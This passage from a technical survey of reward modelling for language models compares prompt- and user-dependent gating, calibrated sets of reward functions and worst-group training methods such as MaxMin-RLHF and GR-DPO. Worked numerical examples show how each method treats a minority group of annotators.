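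A direct test would need two series of datasets. In the first, the total would grow while each group's share stayed fixed, so added comparisons would reduce only estimation error. In the second, the smaller group would supply a fixed number of comparisons while the larger group supplied a growing number. If the worked example is a good guide, the smaller group's loss under fitted weights would settle at a constant level in the first series, which could be above or below its loss under equal weights, depending on the pool. In the second series, its loss would keep rising towards the level it would reach if the group supplied no data.

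## Letting the weights depend on the prompt or the user

Fixed weights leave an objective gap because everyone gets the same weights on every prompt. A gate is a small neural network that removes this restriction by setting the weights for each prompt or user. A small group can then, in principle, have weights that suit it without changing everyone else's.

### How a gate works

Papers on gates usually call the reward models in the pool experts. The gate's input is a list of numbers describing the prompt, the user or both. For a prompt, this is often the hidden state that a language model has computed by the last word. From these features the gate computes one number $a_k$ per expert, and a softmax turns the numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

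$$g_k(x) = \frac{e^{a_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{a_j(x)}}, \qquad r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x)\, r_k(x, y).$$

If the gate outputs 2, 1 and 0, for example, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The developer trains the gate on comparisons with the usual log loss, and either freezes the experts or trains them at the same time.

If the weights depend only on the prompt, they are the same for both responses, and the combined margin is $M = \sum_k g_k m_k$. The downward push on the loss from raising $a_k$ is then

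$$\big(1 - \sigma(M)\big)\, g_k\, (m_k - M).$$

An expert gains weight on a kind of prompt when it scores the preferred response above the rejected one by a wider margin than the combined score does. The size of the update is also proportional to the expert's current weight. With the same margins, an expert with a weight of 0.01 gets an update one-fiftieth the size it would get at 0.5, so an expert that loses nearly all its weight early in training may never regain it.

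### Two groups behind one prompt

In the earlier example, group A supplies 80% of the comparisons and group B 20%, and their reward models return +2 and −2 on contested pairs. A gate that takes the user's group as input can put almost all the weight on that group's own model. Each group's loss then falls to 0.365, the lowest possible, from 0.434 for A and 1.186 for B with fixed fitted weights.

If the gate receives only the prompt, and both groups send the same prompts, it cannot distinguish the groups. Its best margin is again 0.987, and both losses are the same as with fixed weights. Collecting more comparisons does not change this.

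Real prompts often give partial evidence about who wrote them. Suppose half of B's comparisons are on Polish prompts, where B supplies 80% of the data, and half are on English prompts, where it supplies 11%. A gate that responds to the prompt's language gives these results on contested pairs.

| Prompt | Margin | Loss for A | Loss for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | −0.987 | 1.186 | 0.434 |
| English | 1.348 | 0.392 | 1.418 |

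B's average loss falls from 1.186 to 0.926, but the members of B who write in English are worse off than with fixed weights, because their language now counts as evidence that they belong to A. A developer who measured only B's average would miss this.

### ArmoRM: a gate on the prompt

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early gate for language model rewards. Its system, ArmoRM, has one frozen language model with 8 billion parameters and a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The gate adjusts the weights to the prompt so that safety counts heavily when a prompt could provoke a dangerous answer, and much less when someone needs help with mathematics.

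Most of the 19 ratings rose with length, and positive weights would have passed that bias on to the reward. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero. They then trained only the gate and one overall scaling factor on ten preference datasets. The gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and about six million parameters, whereas fixed weights would need 19 parameters.

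On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, ArmoRM scored 89.0. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size, whose parameters ArmoRM started from, scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from reasoning and difficult chat questions, while accuracy on easy chat fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. The published comparison doesn't include a version with fixed weights on the same ratings, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the gate. In the ENCORE experiments on ten safety rules, a gate beat equal weights by only half a point.

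ArmoRM's gate can give more weight to the qualities that matter for a particular prompt. But it has no information about the user, so two people who send the same prompt get the same weights.

### MiCRo: mixing probabilities, then adding context

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, start from the assumption that the comparisons come from several unlabelled groups. They mix the experts' predicted probabilities, where ArmoRM mixes scores:

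$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x)\, \sigma\big(r_k(x, y_1) - r_k(x, y_2)\big).$$

Mixing the experts' scores means that a comparison pushes every expert in the same direction during training. Mixing their probabilities instead gives the comparison more effect on the experts that already predict it well, which lets an expert specialise in one kind of preference.

Shen and colleagues also prove that a single reward function leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Suppose there are $K$ groups, each with a share of at least $\rho$ on every prompt, and $p_k$ is group $k$'s probability of preferring the first response. Their argument gives

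$$L(r) \;\geq\; H + 2\rho K\, \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_k(p_k)\big],$$

where $H$ is the loss that would remain if the developer knew each person's group and preferences exactly. In the two-group example, $H$ is 0.365 and the second term is 2 × 0.2 × 2 × 0.145 = 0.116. The actual excess is 0.220.

The published theorem averages each $p_k$ over pairs of responses before taking the variance, which can make the bound uninformative. If both responses are independent samples from the same language model, every group's average is one half, so the variance is zero. The version above takes the variance pair by pair, which an earlier step of the proof allows.

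The theorem covers any function that gives a prompt and a response one score, including the score from a prompt-only gate. Mixing probabilities doesn't avoid the problem either. In the example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reproduce the pooled probability of 0.7285 exactly, and B's loss is still 1.186. To do better, the gate needs some information about the person.

MiCRo's second stage supplies it. The researchers freeze the experts and add a sentence to the prompt that states what the user wants, for instance easy-to-follow instructions. For each comparison they compute every expert's log loss $L_k$ and set target weights with a rule called Hedge:

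$$g_k^{\text{target}} \;\propto\; g_k\, e^{-L_k/\tau}.$$

They then train the gate to output these targets. If the gate starts at equal weights and a member of B chooses the second response on a contested pair, the two losses are 2.13 and 0.13. With $\tau = 1$, the target for B's expert is 0.88. The researchers set $\tau$ to 0.001 or less, which puts nearly all the weight on whichever expert predicted that one choice best. An atypical choice therefore produces a badly wrong target, and training has to average out the error over other comparisons.

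MiCRo was tested on RPR, a dataset in which each comparison comes with a stated criterion, such as creativity or scientific rigour. The next table gives the average accuracy over nine criteria and the lowest accuracy on any single criterion, for experts trained on two other datasets. MiCRo's gate had 50 labelled examples per criterion.

| Training data | Measure | Single reward | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
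|---|---|---|---|---|
| preference-700K | Average | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| preference-700K | Worst criterion | 60.7% | 62.5% | 67.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Average | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Worst criterion | 61.8% | 62.5% | 66.7% |

The worst criterion improves more than the average does with the preference-700K experts, and slightly more with the HelpSteer2 experts. But each criterion has only 53 to 104 test comparisons, so a gain of 4 or 5 points could be due to chance. The criteria are also only stand-ins for groups of people, and the added sentence tells the gate which criterion applies.

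With experts trained on RPR itself, average accuracy rose from 65.9% for a single reward to 82.2%. The gate did poorly on creativity, even though one of the experts predicted 90.3% of those comparisons correctly. The gated score reached only 62.8% with 50 labelled examples per criterion, 66.2% with 100 and 66.7% with 150, all below the single reward's 68.1%.

### PrefMoE: more annotators, the same number of comparisons

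*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gates in reward models for simulated robots. The researchers trained a reward model with four experts on about 2,000 pairs of short recordings of a robot's movements, which annotators had compared. The gate's input is the recording, so the two recordings in a pair can get different weights. It receives no information about the annotator.

The researchers took labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators and kept the total number of comparisons the same. Policies trained with the gated version scored about equally well on locomotion tasks whatever the number of annotators. Policies trained with a single expert were about as good with 10 annotators but got worse as the number grew. With 100 annotators, they averaged 77.4, against 84.3 for the gated version.

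This result suggests that a gate can handle more varied preferences without more data. The amount of data never changed, so the result doesn't show the effect of adding more. The score also measures how well the robot moves by the benchmark's own standard, so disagreement among annotators matters only as an obstacle to meeting that standard. Predictions for an annotator with unusual tastes could have been poor throughout without affecting the score.

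### More data can teach a gate who is asking

The argument that gates protect minorities depends on people's choices revealing their group. In the two-group example, a member of B is 7.4 times as likely as a member of A to choose the second response on a contested pair. A new user has a 20% chance of belonging to B. That chance rises to 65% after one such choice, 93% after two and 99% after three.

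Suppose a gate starts from the 80:20 split, updates its weights in this way and mixes the two models' probabilities. The table gives the expected loss for a member of B on the next contested pair, allowing for the 12% of choices that go the other way.

| Contested pairs the user has already judged | Expected loss for a member of B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.40 |

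The loss approaches 0.365, so more data does close the objective gap here, but only if each user supplies more comparisons. If one pair in ten is contested, a user has to make about 50 comparisons to cover five contested pairs. If the dataset grew only because new people joined and gave a few comparisons each, every one of them would stay near the top of the table.

Adding raters still helps a model learn which preferences exist. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives an error bound for people outside the training data. With a fixed number of raters, the bound stays above zero even if each rater supplies unlimited comparisons. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different rater. A developer therefore needs many raters to learn the range of preferences, and several comparisons from each user to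 learn which preferences that user has.

### Why small groups may still lose

The calculation assumed a gate that already had an accurate expert for each group. But a small group supplies few examples for training its expert or the gate, and most users supply few comparisons. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, compared several personalised reward models on PRISM, where users had an average of six conversations each. A single reward model shared by all users predicted 64.4% of choices correctly. Four of the five earlier personalised methods scored between 61.5% and 64.3%, and the fifth at best matched the shared model.

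The researchers' own method gives each user separate weights on two shared reward functions. It learns starting weights that adapt well to a new user in a single training step, and its average accuracy was 65.3%. A version with slightly lower average accuracy was right only about 38% of the time for the tenth of users it predicted worst. That figure is low partly by chance, because ranking users by measured accuracy puts those with unlucky test comparisons at the bottom. Giving extra weight to hard-to-predict users in training raised the figure by less than a percentage point.

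Experts can also fail to specialise. Without a loss term that rewards equal use of the experts, PrefMoE's gate put all its weight on one expert within 1,000 training epochs, as the formula for the push suggests. But equal use can also disadvantage a small group. With four experts, each gets an average weight of 25%, so a group with 5% of the data has to share its expert with people who may want something else.

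In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) examined what the experts in such models learn. MiCRo and a plain gate spread their weights almost evenly on every prompt, and their experts' margins had correlations of 0.53 and 0.59. They then added terms to the loss that favour concentrated weights on each prompt, equal use overall and uncorrelated margins. The correlation dropped to 0.01, and average accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points.

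The distinct experts were much easier to adapt. With 50 examples of an RPR criterion, their accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while MiCRo's rose by 9.4 points to 53.3%. On a dataset of simulated individual users, the distinct experts gained 2.5 points and MiCRo lost 0.9. Shen and colleagues reported much higher RPR figures, perhaps because they included the criterion in the prompt, as input to the frozen language model. Even their single reward scored 80.0% after training on preference-700K, compared with 45.2% here.

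Giving an expert a high weight for some people doesn't prove that it serves them. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) point out that the weights show which prompts an expert receives, not how it scores the responses. In one of their tests on Reddit data, experts were right on only about 52% of the comparisons where their weights were highest. They also warn that their method for describing experts may miss preferences that are rare in the training data.

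Methods that infer the user from past choices have a similar weakness. Variational preference learning (2024) trains an encoder to turn a user's earlier comparisons into a short vector that the reward model takes as input. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how this encoder can collapse and return nearly the same vector for everyone. The paper tests for this by reversing all of a user's choices, which should produce a clearly different vector if the encoder works. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) finds that the problem also arises when each user's data stay on a separate device, where small samples also make the vectors unstable. After a collapse, the reward model again applies a single reward to all users, and the objective gap returns.

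### When the policy does not know the user

A gate can predict every group's choices and still fail to protect anyone if the policy receives only the prompt, because training then maximises the reward averaged over the people who send that prompt. In the example, a gate that uses each group's own model gives an average margin of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = +1.2 on contested pairs, which favours A's response more strongly than the margin of 0.987 from fixed fitted weights.

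With $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that gives each response half the time, B's loss under the resulting policy is 1.12 by the measure used earlier. It is 1.00 with fixed fitted weights and 0.43 with equal weights, so the most accurate reward produces the worst policy for B. If the policy also receives the user's group, it can give each group its ideal mix of responses, and the loss is zero for both.

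*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) trains several expert policies directly on comparisons and mixes them using a gate, whose weights depend on the prompt or on information about the user. Building the gate into the policy removes the mismatch between reward and policy, but only if that information is available when the user writes.

### Keeping several reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid combining the scores at all. They keep a small set of reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to 1, and each function casts a vote on every pair of responses. The weighted vote for the first response is

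$$\hat p(x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x, y_1) > r_j(x, y_2)\big].$$

The set is pairwise calibrated if this vote matches $p^\star$, the fraction of people who prefer the first response. It is $\varepsilon$-calibrated if the average of $(\hat p - p^\star)^2$ is at most $\varepsilon$. If 80% of people prefer the first response, the set can match that fraction exactly with two functions, one with weight 0.8 that votes for the first response and one with weight 0.2 that votes for the second. A single function has to vote 0 or 1, so its squared error is at least 0.04.

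Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that an approximately calibrated one can be small, with a number of functions proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. To build one, they train the first reward model to match the fraction of annotators who chose each response. They then train the next on the remaining error, readjust all the weights, and repeat. The method requires several annotators per pair of responses but no record of who they were.

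On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single voting function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at about six models. The result is limited because the comparison counts every score as a full vote. This excludes an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which can also predict an 80:20 split, with a margin of 1.39. The advantage of separate reward models is in policy training, where each can train its own policy, while a policy trained on the single margin moves towards the majority's response.

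More data makes the fractions more precise, and the minority doesn't disappear as the data grow, because the method also fits its share of the votes. But the fractions don't show which people hold which views. If two pairs each split 80:20, the same fifth of people may be in the minority both times, or two different fifths. The data are the same in both cases, so a calibrated set may contain no reward function that matches any actual group.

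An optional pruning step also carries a risk for small groups. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population and keep the set approximately calibrated. Suppose the members of each group agree with one another, and groups A and B disagree only on contested pairs. B's function then disagrees with a random person four times as often as A's does. A cutoff at three times the lowest possible disagreement rate, which the theorem permits, would remove B's function.

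Halpern and colleagues suggest several ways to use the policies. A system can show the user responses from all of them or merge those responses into one answer, so B's preferred response at least contributes to the result. It can pick a policy at random according to the weights, which gives members of both groups a response from B's policy 20% of the time. Or it can pick the policy that fits the user's stated preference, which serves both groups well if users say what they want.

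## Training for the worst-served group

A gate or a set of separate policies can serve opposed groups well only if users reveal in some way what they prefer. If they don't, everyone has to share one set of weights. The developer can still fit those weights to a different loss. Ordinary fitting minimises the average loss over all comparisons, while worst-group training minimises the highest loss of any group:

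$$\min_w \max_g L_g(w).$$

Here $L_g(w)$ is the average log loss over group $g$'s comparisons. The formula doesn't weight groups by size, so a group with 1% of the data can determine the result if its loss is the highest.

### Raising the importance of groups with high loss

The maximum is hard to minimise directly, because the group with the highest loss can change from one step to the next. A common method gives each group an importance $\alpha_g$. The importances are never negative and add up to 1, and the problem becomes

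$$\min_w \max_\alpha \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(w).$$

This has the same solution, because the weighted sum is largest when all the importance is on the group with the highest loss. Each round of the algorithm has two steps:

1. Multiply each group's importance by $e^{\eta L_g}$, then rescale the importances so that they add up to 1. The constant $\eta$ sets how fast importance moves towards groups with high loss.
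2. Take a gradient step that lowers the loss weighted by the new importances.

In the 80:20 two-group example, only the margin $M$ on contested pairs depends on the weights. The slope of the weighted loss with respect to $M$ is $\sigma(M) - p$, where $p = 0.881\,\alpha_A + 0.119\,\alpha_B$ is the weighted probability of choosing the first response. Suppose the algorithm starts from the ordinary fitted weights, with importances equal to the group shares, $\eta = 1$ and a step size of 4.

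In the first round, A's importance becomes 0.8 × $e^{0.434}$ = 1.235 and B's becomes 0.2 × $e^{1.186}$ = 0.655. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.654 and 0.346. The slope is then 0.728 − 0.617 = 0.111, and the step lowers the margin from 0.987 to 0.541. In the second round, the losses are 0.523 and 0.935, the importances become 0.555 and 0.445, and the margin falls to 0.182.

| | Importance of A | Importance of B | Margin | Loss for A | Loss for B |
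|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.987 | 0.434 | 1.186 |
| After round 1 | 0.654 | 0.346 | 0.541 | 0.523 | 0.935 |
| After round 2 | 0.555 | 0.445 | 0.182 | 0.628 | 0.767 |

By the fifth round, the margin is about 0.01. It settles at 0, where both groups have a loss of 0.693. No other margin gives the worse-served group a lower loss, because moving the margin in either direction raises one group's loss above 0.693.

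Equal weights give the same result as worst-group training when the pool has one model per group. When the pool has four models for A and one for B, equal weights give B a loss of 1.320, while worst-group training still gives 0.693. Worst-group training also gives 0.693 if B's share of the comparisons falls to 10%, where ordinary fitted weights give 1.464. Adding comparisons from A alone therefore doesn't raise B's loss under worst-group training.

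B's loss is still 0.328 higher than with weights chosen only for B. More data cannot remove that difference, because the two groups want opposite margins and have to share one. Improving B's loss also raises A's loss from 0.434 to 0.693 and the average loss from 0.585 to 0.693.

### Two different minimums

The minimum rule, one of those Hahami and colleagues derive, takes the lowest score separately for each response. Training a policy for the worst-served group instead averages each group's reward over all the policy's responses, then takes the lowest average.

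The two minimums can favour different policies. Suppose two groups score two responses to a prompt as follows, and there is no KL penalty.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Response Y | 1 | 4 | 1 |

A policy trained to maximize the lower of each response's two scores always gives Y, so group A's average reward is 1 and group B's is 4. A policy trained to maximize the lowest group average gives X three eighths of the time and Y the rest, so both groups have an average reward of 2.5.

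Taking the minimum across groups for each response gives a low score to any answer that one group dislikes, even if that group does well on other prompts. Averaging each group's scores across prompts before taking the minimum lets good answers on some prompts offset bad ones on others. A developer might still prefer the stricter per-response rule if some responses would do a group harm that better answers elsewhere could not make up for.

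### MaxMin-RLHF: find the groups, then train for the one with least reward

Chakraborty and colleagues propose MaxMin-RLHF as a response to their own impossibility result for a single pooled reward. The method doesn't need group labels, but it needs to know which comparisons came from the same user, and the developer has to choose the number of groups. It sorts users with expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates between assigning users to groups and refitting a reward model for each group:

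1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. For each user, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to the choices the user made. Assign the user to the model with the highest product.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the users assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Suppose a user made three choices. The first model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, with a product of 0.216. The second gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, with a product of 0.252. The user joins the second model's group, although the first model predicted two of the three choices better.

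The algorithm then trains a single policy for all groups. At each step, it estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, minus the KL penalty, and finds the group with the lowest result. It updates the policy on that group's reward alone, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Comparing rewards between groups makes the arbitrary constants in their scores matter again. If group A's model happened to return scores 5 points higher than group B's, the algorithm could keep training for group B even when group A was worse off. The published algorithm has no step that centres or scales the scores. Log losses don't have this problem, because they depend only on the difference between one model's scores for two responses.

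The main experiment had 30 simulated training users in each group, and EM had assigned all of them correctly by the fourth round. Real groups would probably be harder to separate, because the simulated users had sharply opposed instructions.

The next table compares the resulting policies with policies trained on one pooled reward model. It gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won against the starting model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 judging by each group's preference.

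| What the group wants | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, users split 1:1 | Single reward, users split 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary-level answers (P1A) | 57.50 | 56.00 | 55.11 |
| Expert-level answers (P1B) | 60.00 | 51.97 | 45.08 |
| Short answers (P2A) | 54.50 | 53.73 | 53.96 |
| Detailed answers (P2B) | 56.00 | 54.00 | 45.98 |
| Friendly answers (P3A) | 57.78 | 55.85 | 56.00 |
| Unfriendly answers (P3B) | 55.56 | 52.62 | 45.00 |

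For group P1B, MaxMin-RLHF has a win rate of 60.00%, about 8 points higher than the single reward at 1:1 (51.97%). The gain is 2 points for the group that wants detailed answers and 3 points for the group that wants unfriendly ones. Comparing MaxMin-RLHF with the single reward at 10:1, which won 45.08% for P1B, probably overstates the benefit, because the paper's only results for MaxMin-RLHF apparently come from users split evenly between the groups.

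With only 50 prompts, even the gain of 8 points could be due to chance. All six groups do better with MaxMin-RLHF than with the evenly split single reward, which is mild evidence of a real benefit. But GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the responses, so the results may partly show that the policy learned GPT-4's version of each preference.

The gains for P1A, P2A and P3A would be surprising if protecting one group had to hurt another. They could be noise, or two separate reward models could give the policy more information than one model that blends both groups' preferences. The second explanation would fit the film-review experiment, where one policy could satisfy both groups.

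### GR-DPO: worst-group training without reward models

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply worst-group training directly to the policy. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. Because the exact solution of the policy training problem ties the policy's odds to the reward margin, DPO can read the margin off the policy itself:

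$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO trains the policy to minimise the usual log loss on this margin. GR-DPO minimises the highest group loss instead. The paper calls the general method GRPO, but that abbreviation usually means Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.

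The algorithm draws one comparison at random in each round, so it draws from large groups more often. To correct for this, it divides the comparison's loss by the group's share before updating the importances and the policy. A comparison from a group with a 20% share counts five times. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for convex and bounded losses, the gap between the average policy's worst-group loss and the lowest possible one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. Halving the gap can therefore take four times as many rounds. The proof covers training a language model's last layer alone, but not the whole network.

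GR-DPO also adds the user's group to the prompt. Ramesh and colleagues show that if the policy knows the group and can take any form, each group can have its own ideal policy. Maximising the lowest group's reward then gives the same policies as maximising the average, because improving one group's responses doesn't affect the others. In the two-group example, both groups' losses would be 0.365 under either objective.

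Real policies share parameters across groups and have limited training data and time, so worst-group training can help by directing more of the training to the groups that are hardest to fit. This is the source of its benefit in the GR-DPO experiments. MaxMin-RLHF instead has to settle a conflict between groups that share one policy, which receives no group labels.

The synthetic experiments used two groups, 300 comparisons and 20 repeated runs. Ramesh and colleagues compared GR-DPO with ordinary DPO and with importance weighting, which gives each comparison a fixed weight inversely proportional to its group's size. They tested three cases:

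- When the groups differed only in size, GR-DPO had the lowest worst-group loss, but its lead over importance weighting was smaller than when the groups also differed in other ways.
- When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, importance weighting was identical to ordinary DPO, and GR-DPO did better than both.
- When the groups differed in both respects, GR-DPO had a clear lead over both alternatives.

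Importance weighting thus recovers much of the benefit of worst-group training when the groups differ only in size. In the two-group example it recovers all of the benefit, because giving each group half the weight also produces a margin of 0. But if B's members chose the second response only 60% of the time, not 88%, equal weights would give a margin of 0.577 and losses of 0.514 for A and 0.792 for B. Worst-group training would move the margin to 0 and make both losses 0.693, an adjustment that fixed weights based on group size cannot make.

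Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as preferred to another answer chosen at random. They used IPO, a variant of DPO that replaces the log loss with a squared loss. Over five runs, the worst-group version of IPO had a lower maximum loss and a higher minimum accuracy than the ordinary version, and the five countries' losses were closer together.

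As training went on, the algorithm gave more weight to the two countries that were hardest to predict. If the results list the groups in the same order as the data description, these were Egypt and Japan, with 570 and 712 questions. China had only 309, so the worst-served group was probably not the smallest. The model already predicted the two hardest countries less accurately before preference training began, which suggests that the problem came from the starting model.

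This experiment rewards the majority answer within each country, so it provides little evidence about people who disagree with most others in their country. It also compares policies that are given the country, rather than comparing fitted weights with equal weights on a pool of reward models.

### Adaptive weights in a federated system

MaxMin-RLHF and GR-DPO need all the preference data in one place. In a federated system, each group keeps its data on its own server. A central server sends out the policy's responses, each group returns scores for them, and the central server combines the scores before updating the policy.

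Srewa and colleagues compared the average, minimum and maximum of those scores with an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups with low scores in the past. Let $h_g$ be group $g$'s past score, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $G$ groups, the weights and the combined reward are

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(1-h_j)/T}}, \qquad r = \log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\right),$$

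with $T = 0.1$. Since the weights and scores all lie between 0 and 1, the combined reward behaves much like a weighted average. If two groups have past scores of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. If their current scores are also 0.8 and 0.7, a small improvement for the second group raises the combined reward about 3.7 times as much as the same improvement for the first.

The extra influence fades as the second group catches up. With scores of 0.80 and 0.79, the second group has only about 1.1 times as much influence as the first. In worst-group training, by contrast, a group's importance keeps growing as long as its loss is higher than the others'. The adaptive rule is therefore a compromise between training for the average and training for the worst group, and it may not reach the lowest possible worst-group loss.

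Srewa and colleagues measure equality between groups with a fairness index. For each question, they divide the standard deviation of the groups' scores by their mean to get a ratio $c$. The index is the average of $1/(1+c^2)$ over all questions. It equals 1 when every group has the same score, however low that score is. Two groups that both score 0.3 have an index of 1, while two groups that score 0.6 and 0.9 have an index of 0.96, although both of these score higher.

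In one task, the policy had to rank the possible answers to a survey question by their popularity in each country. The score gives credit for each answer in the right position, with more credit for higher positions. The table shows the results when this score was also the training reward.

| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
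| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The adaptive rule has the highest fairness index and the highest average, but the worst-off group scores highest under the plain average. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, but the results table lists that figure as its average score. The minimum rule has the lowest score in every column. It takes the lowest score separately for each question, so its poor result is not evidence against methods such as MaxMin-RLHF, which compare group averages. The worst-group scores differ by at most 0.03 and the table gives no error ranges, so the order of the rules could easily change in another run.

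*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) develops the adaptive rule further. It updates each group's past score to 0.8 times its old value plus 0.2 times its latest average score, which smooths out brief fluctuations. The rule switches to a plain average when the fairness index reaches 0.99, up from 0.9 in the earlier version.

They tested three small language models on the international surveys and on OpinionQA, a survey dataset divided into US demographic groups. The models had to rank the answers and predict what fraction of a group chose each one. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, where a score of 1 is a perfect match.

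| Task | Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, fractions | Average | 0.970 | 0.839 | 0.812 |
| | Minimum | 1.000 | 0.834 | 0.808 |
| | APPA | 0.999 | 0.861 | 0.843 |
| Countries, ranking | Average | 0.854 | 0.469 | 0.359 |
| | Minimum | 0.873 | 0.475 | 0.420 |
| | APPA | 0.891 | 0.511 | 0.461 |
| US groups, fractions | Average | 0.964 | 0.860 | 0.823 |
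| | Minimum | 0.995 | 0.858 | 0.828 |
| | APPA | 0.994 | 0.872 | 0.842 |
| US groups, ranking | Average | 0.679 | 0.518 | 0.309 |
| | Minimum | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.312 |
| | APPA | 0.714 | 0.503 | 0.315 |

APPA has the highest worst-group score in all four tasks. The paper reports a gain of up to 28% over the average rule, which comes from ranking answers for countries, where the score rose from 0.359 to 0.461. The other three gains are much smaller. For ranking answers by US groups, none of the rules improved on the worst-group score of 0.318 that the model had before reinforcement learning.

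Two rules can have different fairness indexes even when the worst-served group trails the average score by about the same amount. In the first task, the index is almost 1 for the minimum rule and 0.970 for the average rule, but the worst-served group is about 0.03 below the average score under both. The index measures differences on individual questions, many of which cancel out when each group's scores are averaged.

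The results for the other two models are mixed. APPA had the highest average and worst-group scores on both country tasks. But for ranking answers by US groups, the minimum rule gave a slightly higher worst-group score with Llama-3.2-3B (0.294 against 0.285) and with Qwen3-0.6B (0.237 against 0.230). With Qwen3-0.6B, the minimum rule also had a higher average score for predicting fractions in US groups (0.823 against 0.780). Srewa and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-0.6B may be too small to respond well to the adaptive weights.

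Not every country answered every question, so a separate model predicted each group's answers. Those predictions served as both the training target and the standard for evaluation. If they are poor for some group, a high score doesn't mean that the policy matches that group's views. The experiments also use only multiple-choice answers and don't include MaxMin-RLHF or GR-DPO.

The APPA paper criticises MaxMin-RLHF and GR-DPO for updating the policy only on the worst-off group. This is true of MaxMin-RLHF, but in GR-DPO's algorithm every group keeps some weight, and any group's comparison can change the policy.

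### The cost to everyone else

Improving the worst-served group's results can make others worse off. In the APPA experiments, switching from the average rule to the minimum rule lowered Llama-3.2-3B's average score for ranking answers by country from 0.526 to 0.451, while the worst-group score rose only from 0.417 to 0.431.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the highest loss may be too conservative. They propose a trade-off parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1, with the objective

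$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g,$$

where the developer chooses the fixed group weights $\mu_g$. If these are the group shares, $\chi = 0$ gives ordinary fitting and $\chi = 1$ gives worst-group training. The table applies this objective to contested pairs in the two-group example.

| $\chi$ | Margin | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.987 | 0.434 | 1.186 | 0.585 |
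| 0.2 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.881 | 0.617 |
| 0.375 or more | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Small values of $\chi$ help B substantially while raising the average loss only slightly. At $\chi = 0.2$, B's loss has fallen by 0.305 and the average loss has risen by 0.032. Raising $\chi$ to 0.375 lowers B's loss by another 0.188 but raises the average by another 0.076. Beyond that, raising $\chi$ changes nothing, because the two losses are already equal. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work. They also note that worst-group training has little advantage when the groups supply similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

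### Groups whose choices are noisy

A group can have a high loss because the weights serve it badly, or because its members' choices are hard to predict with any weights. Worst-group training treats both cases the same way.

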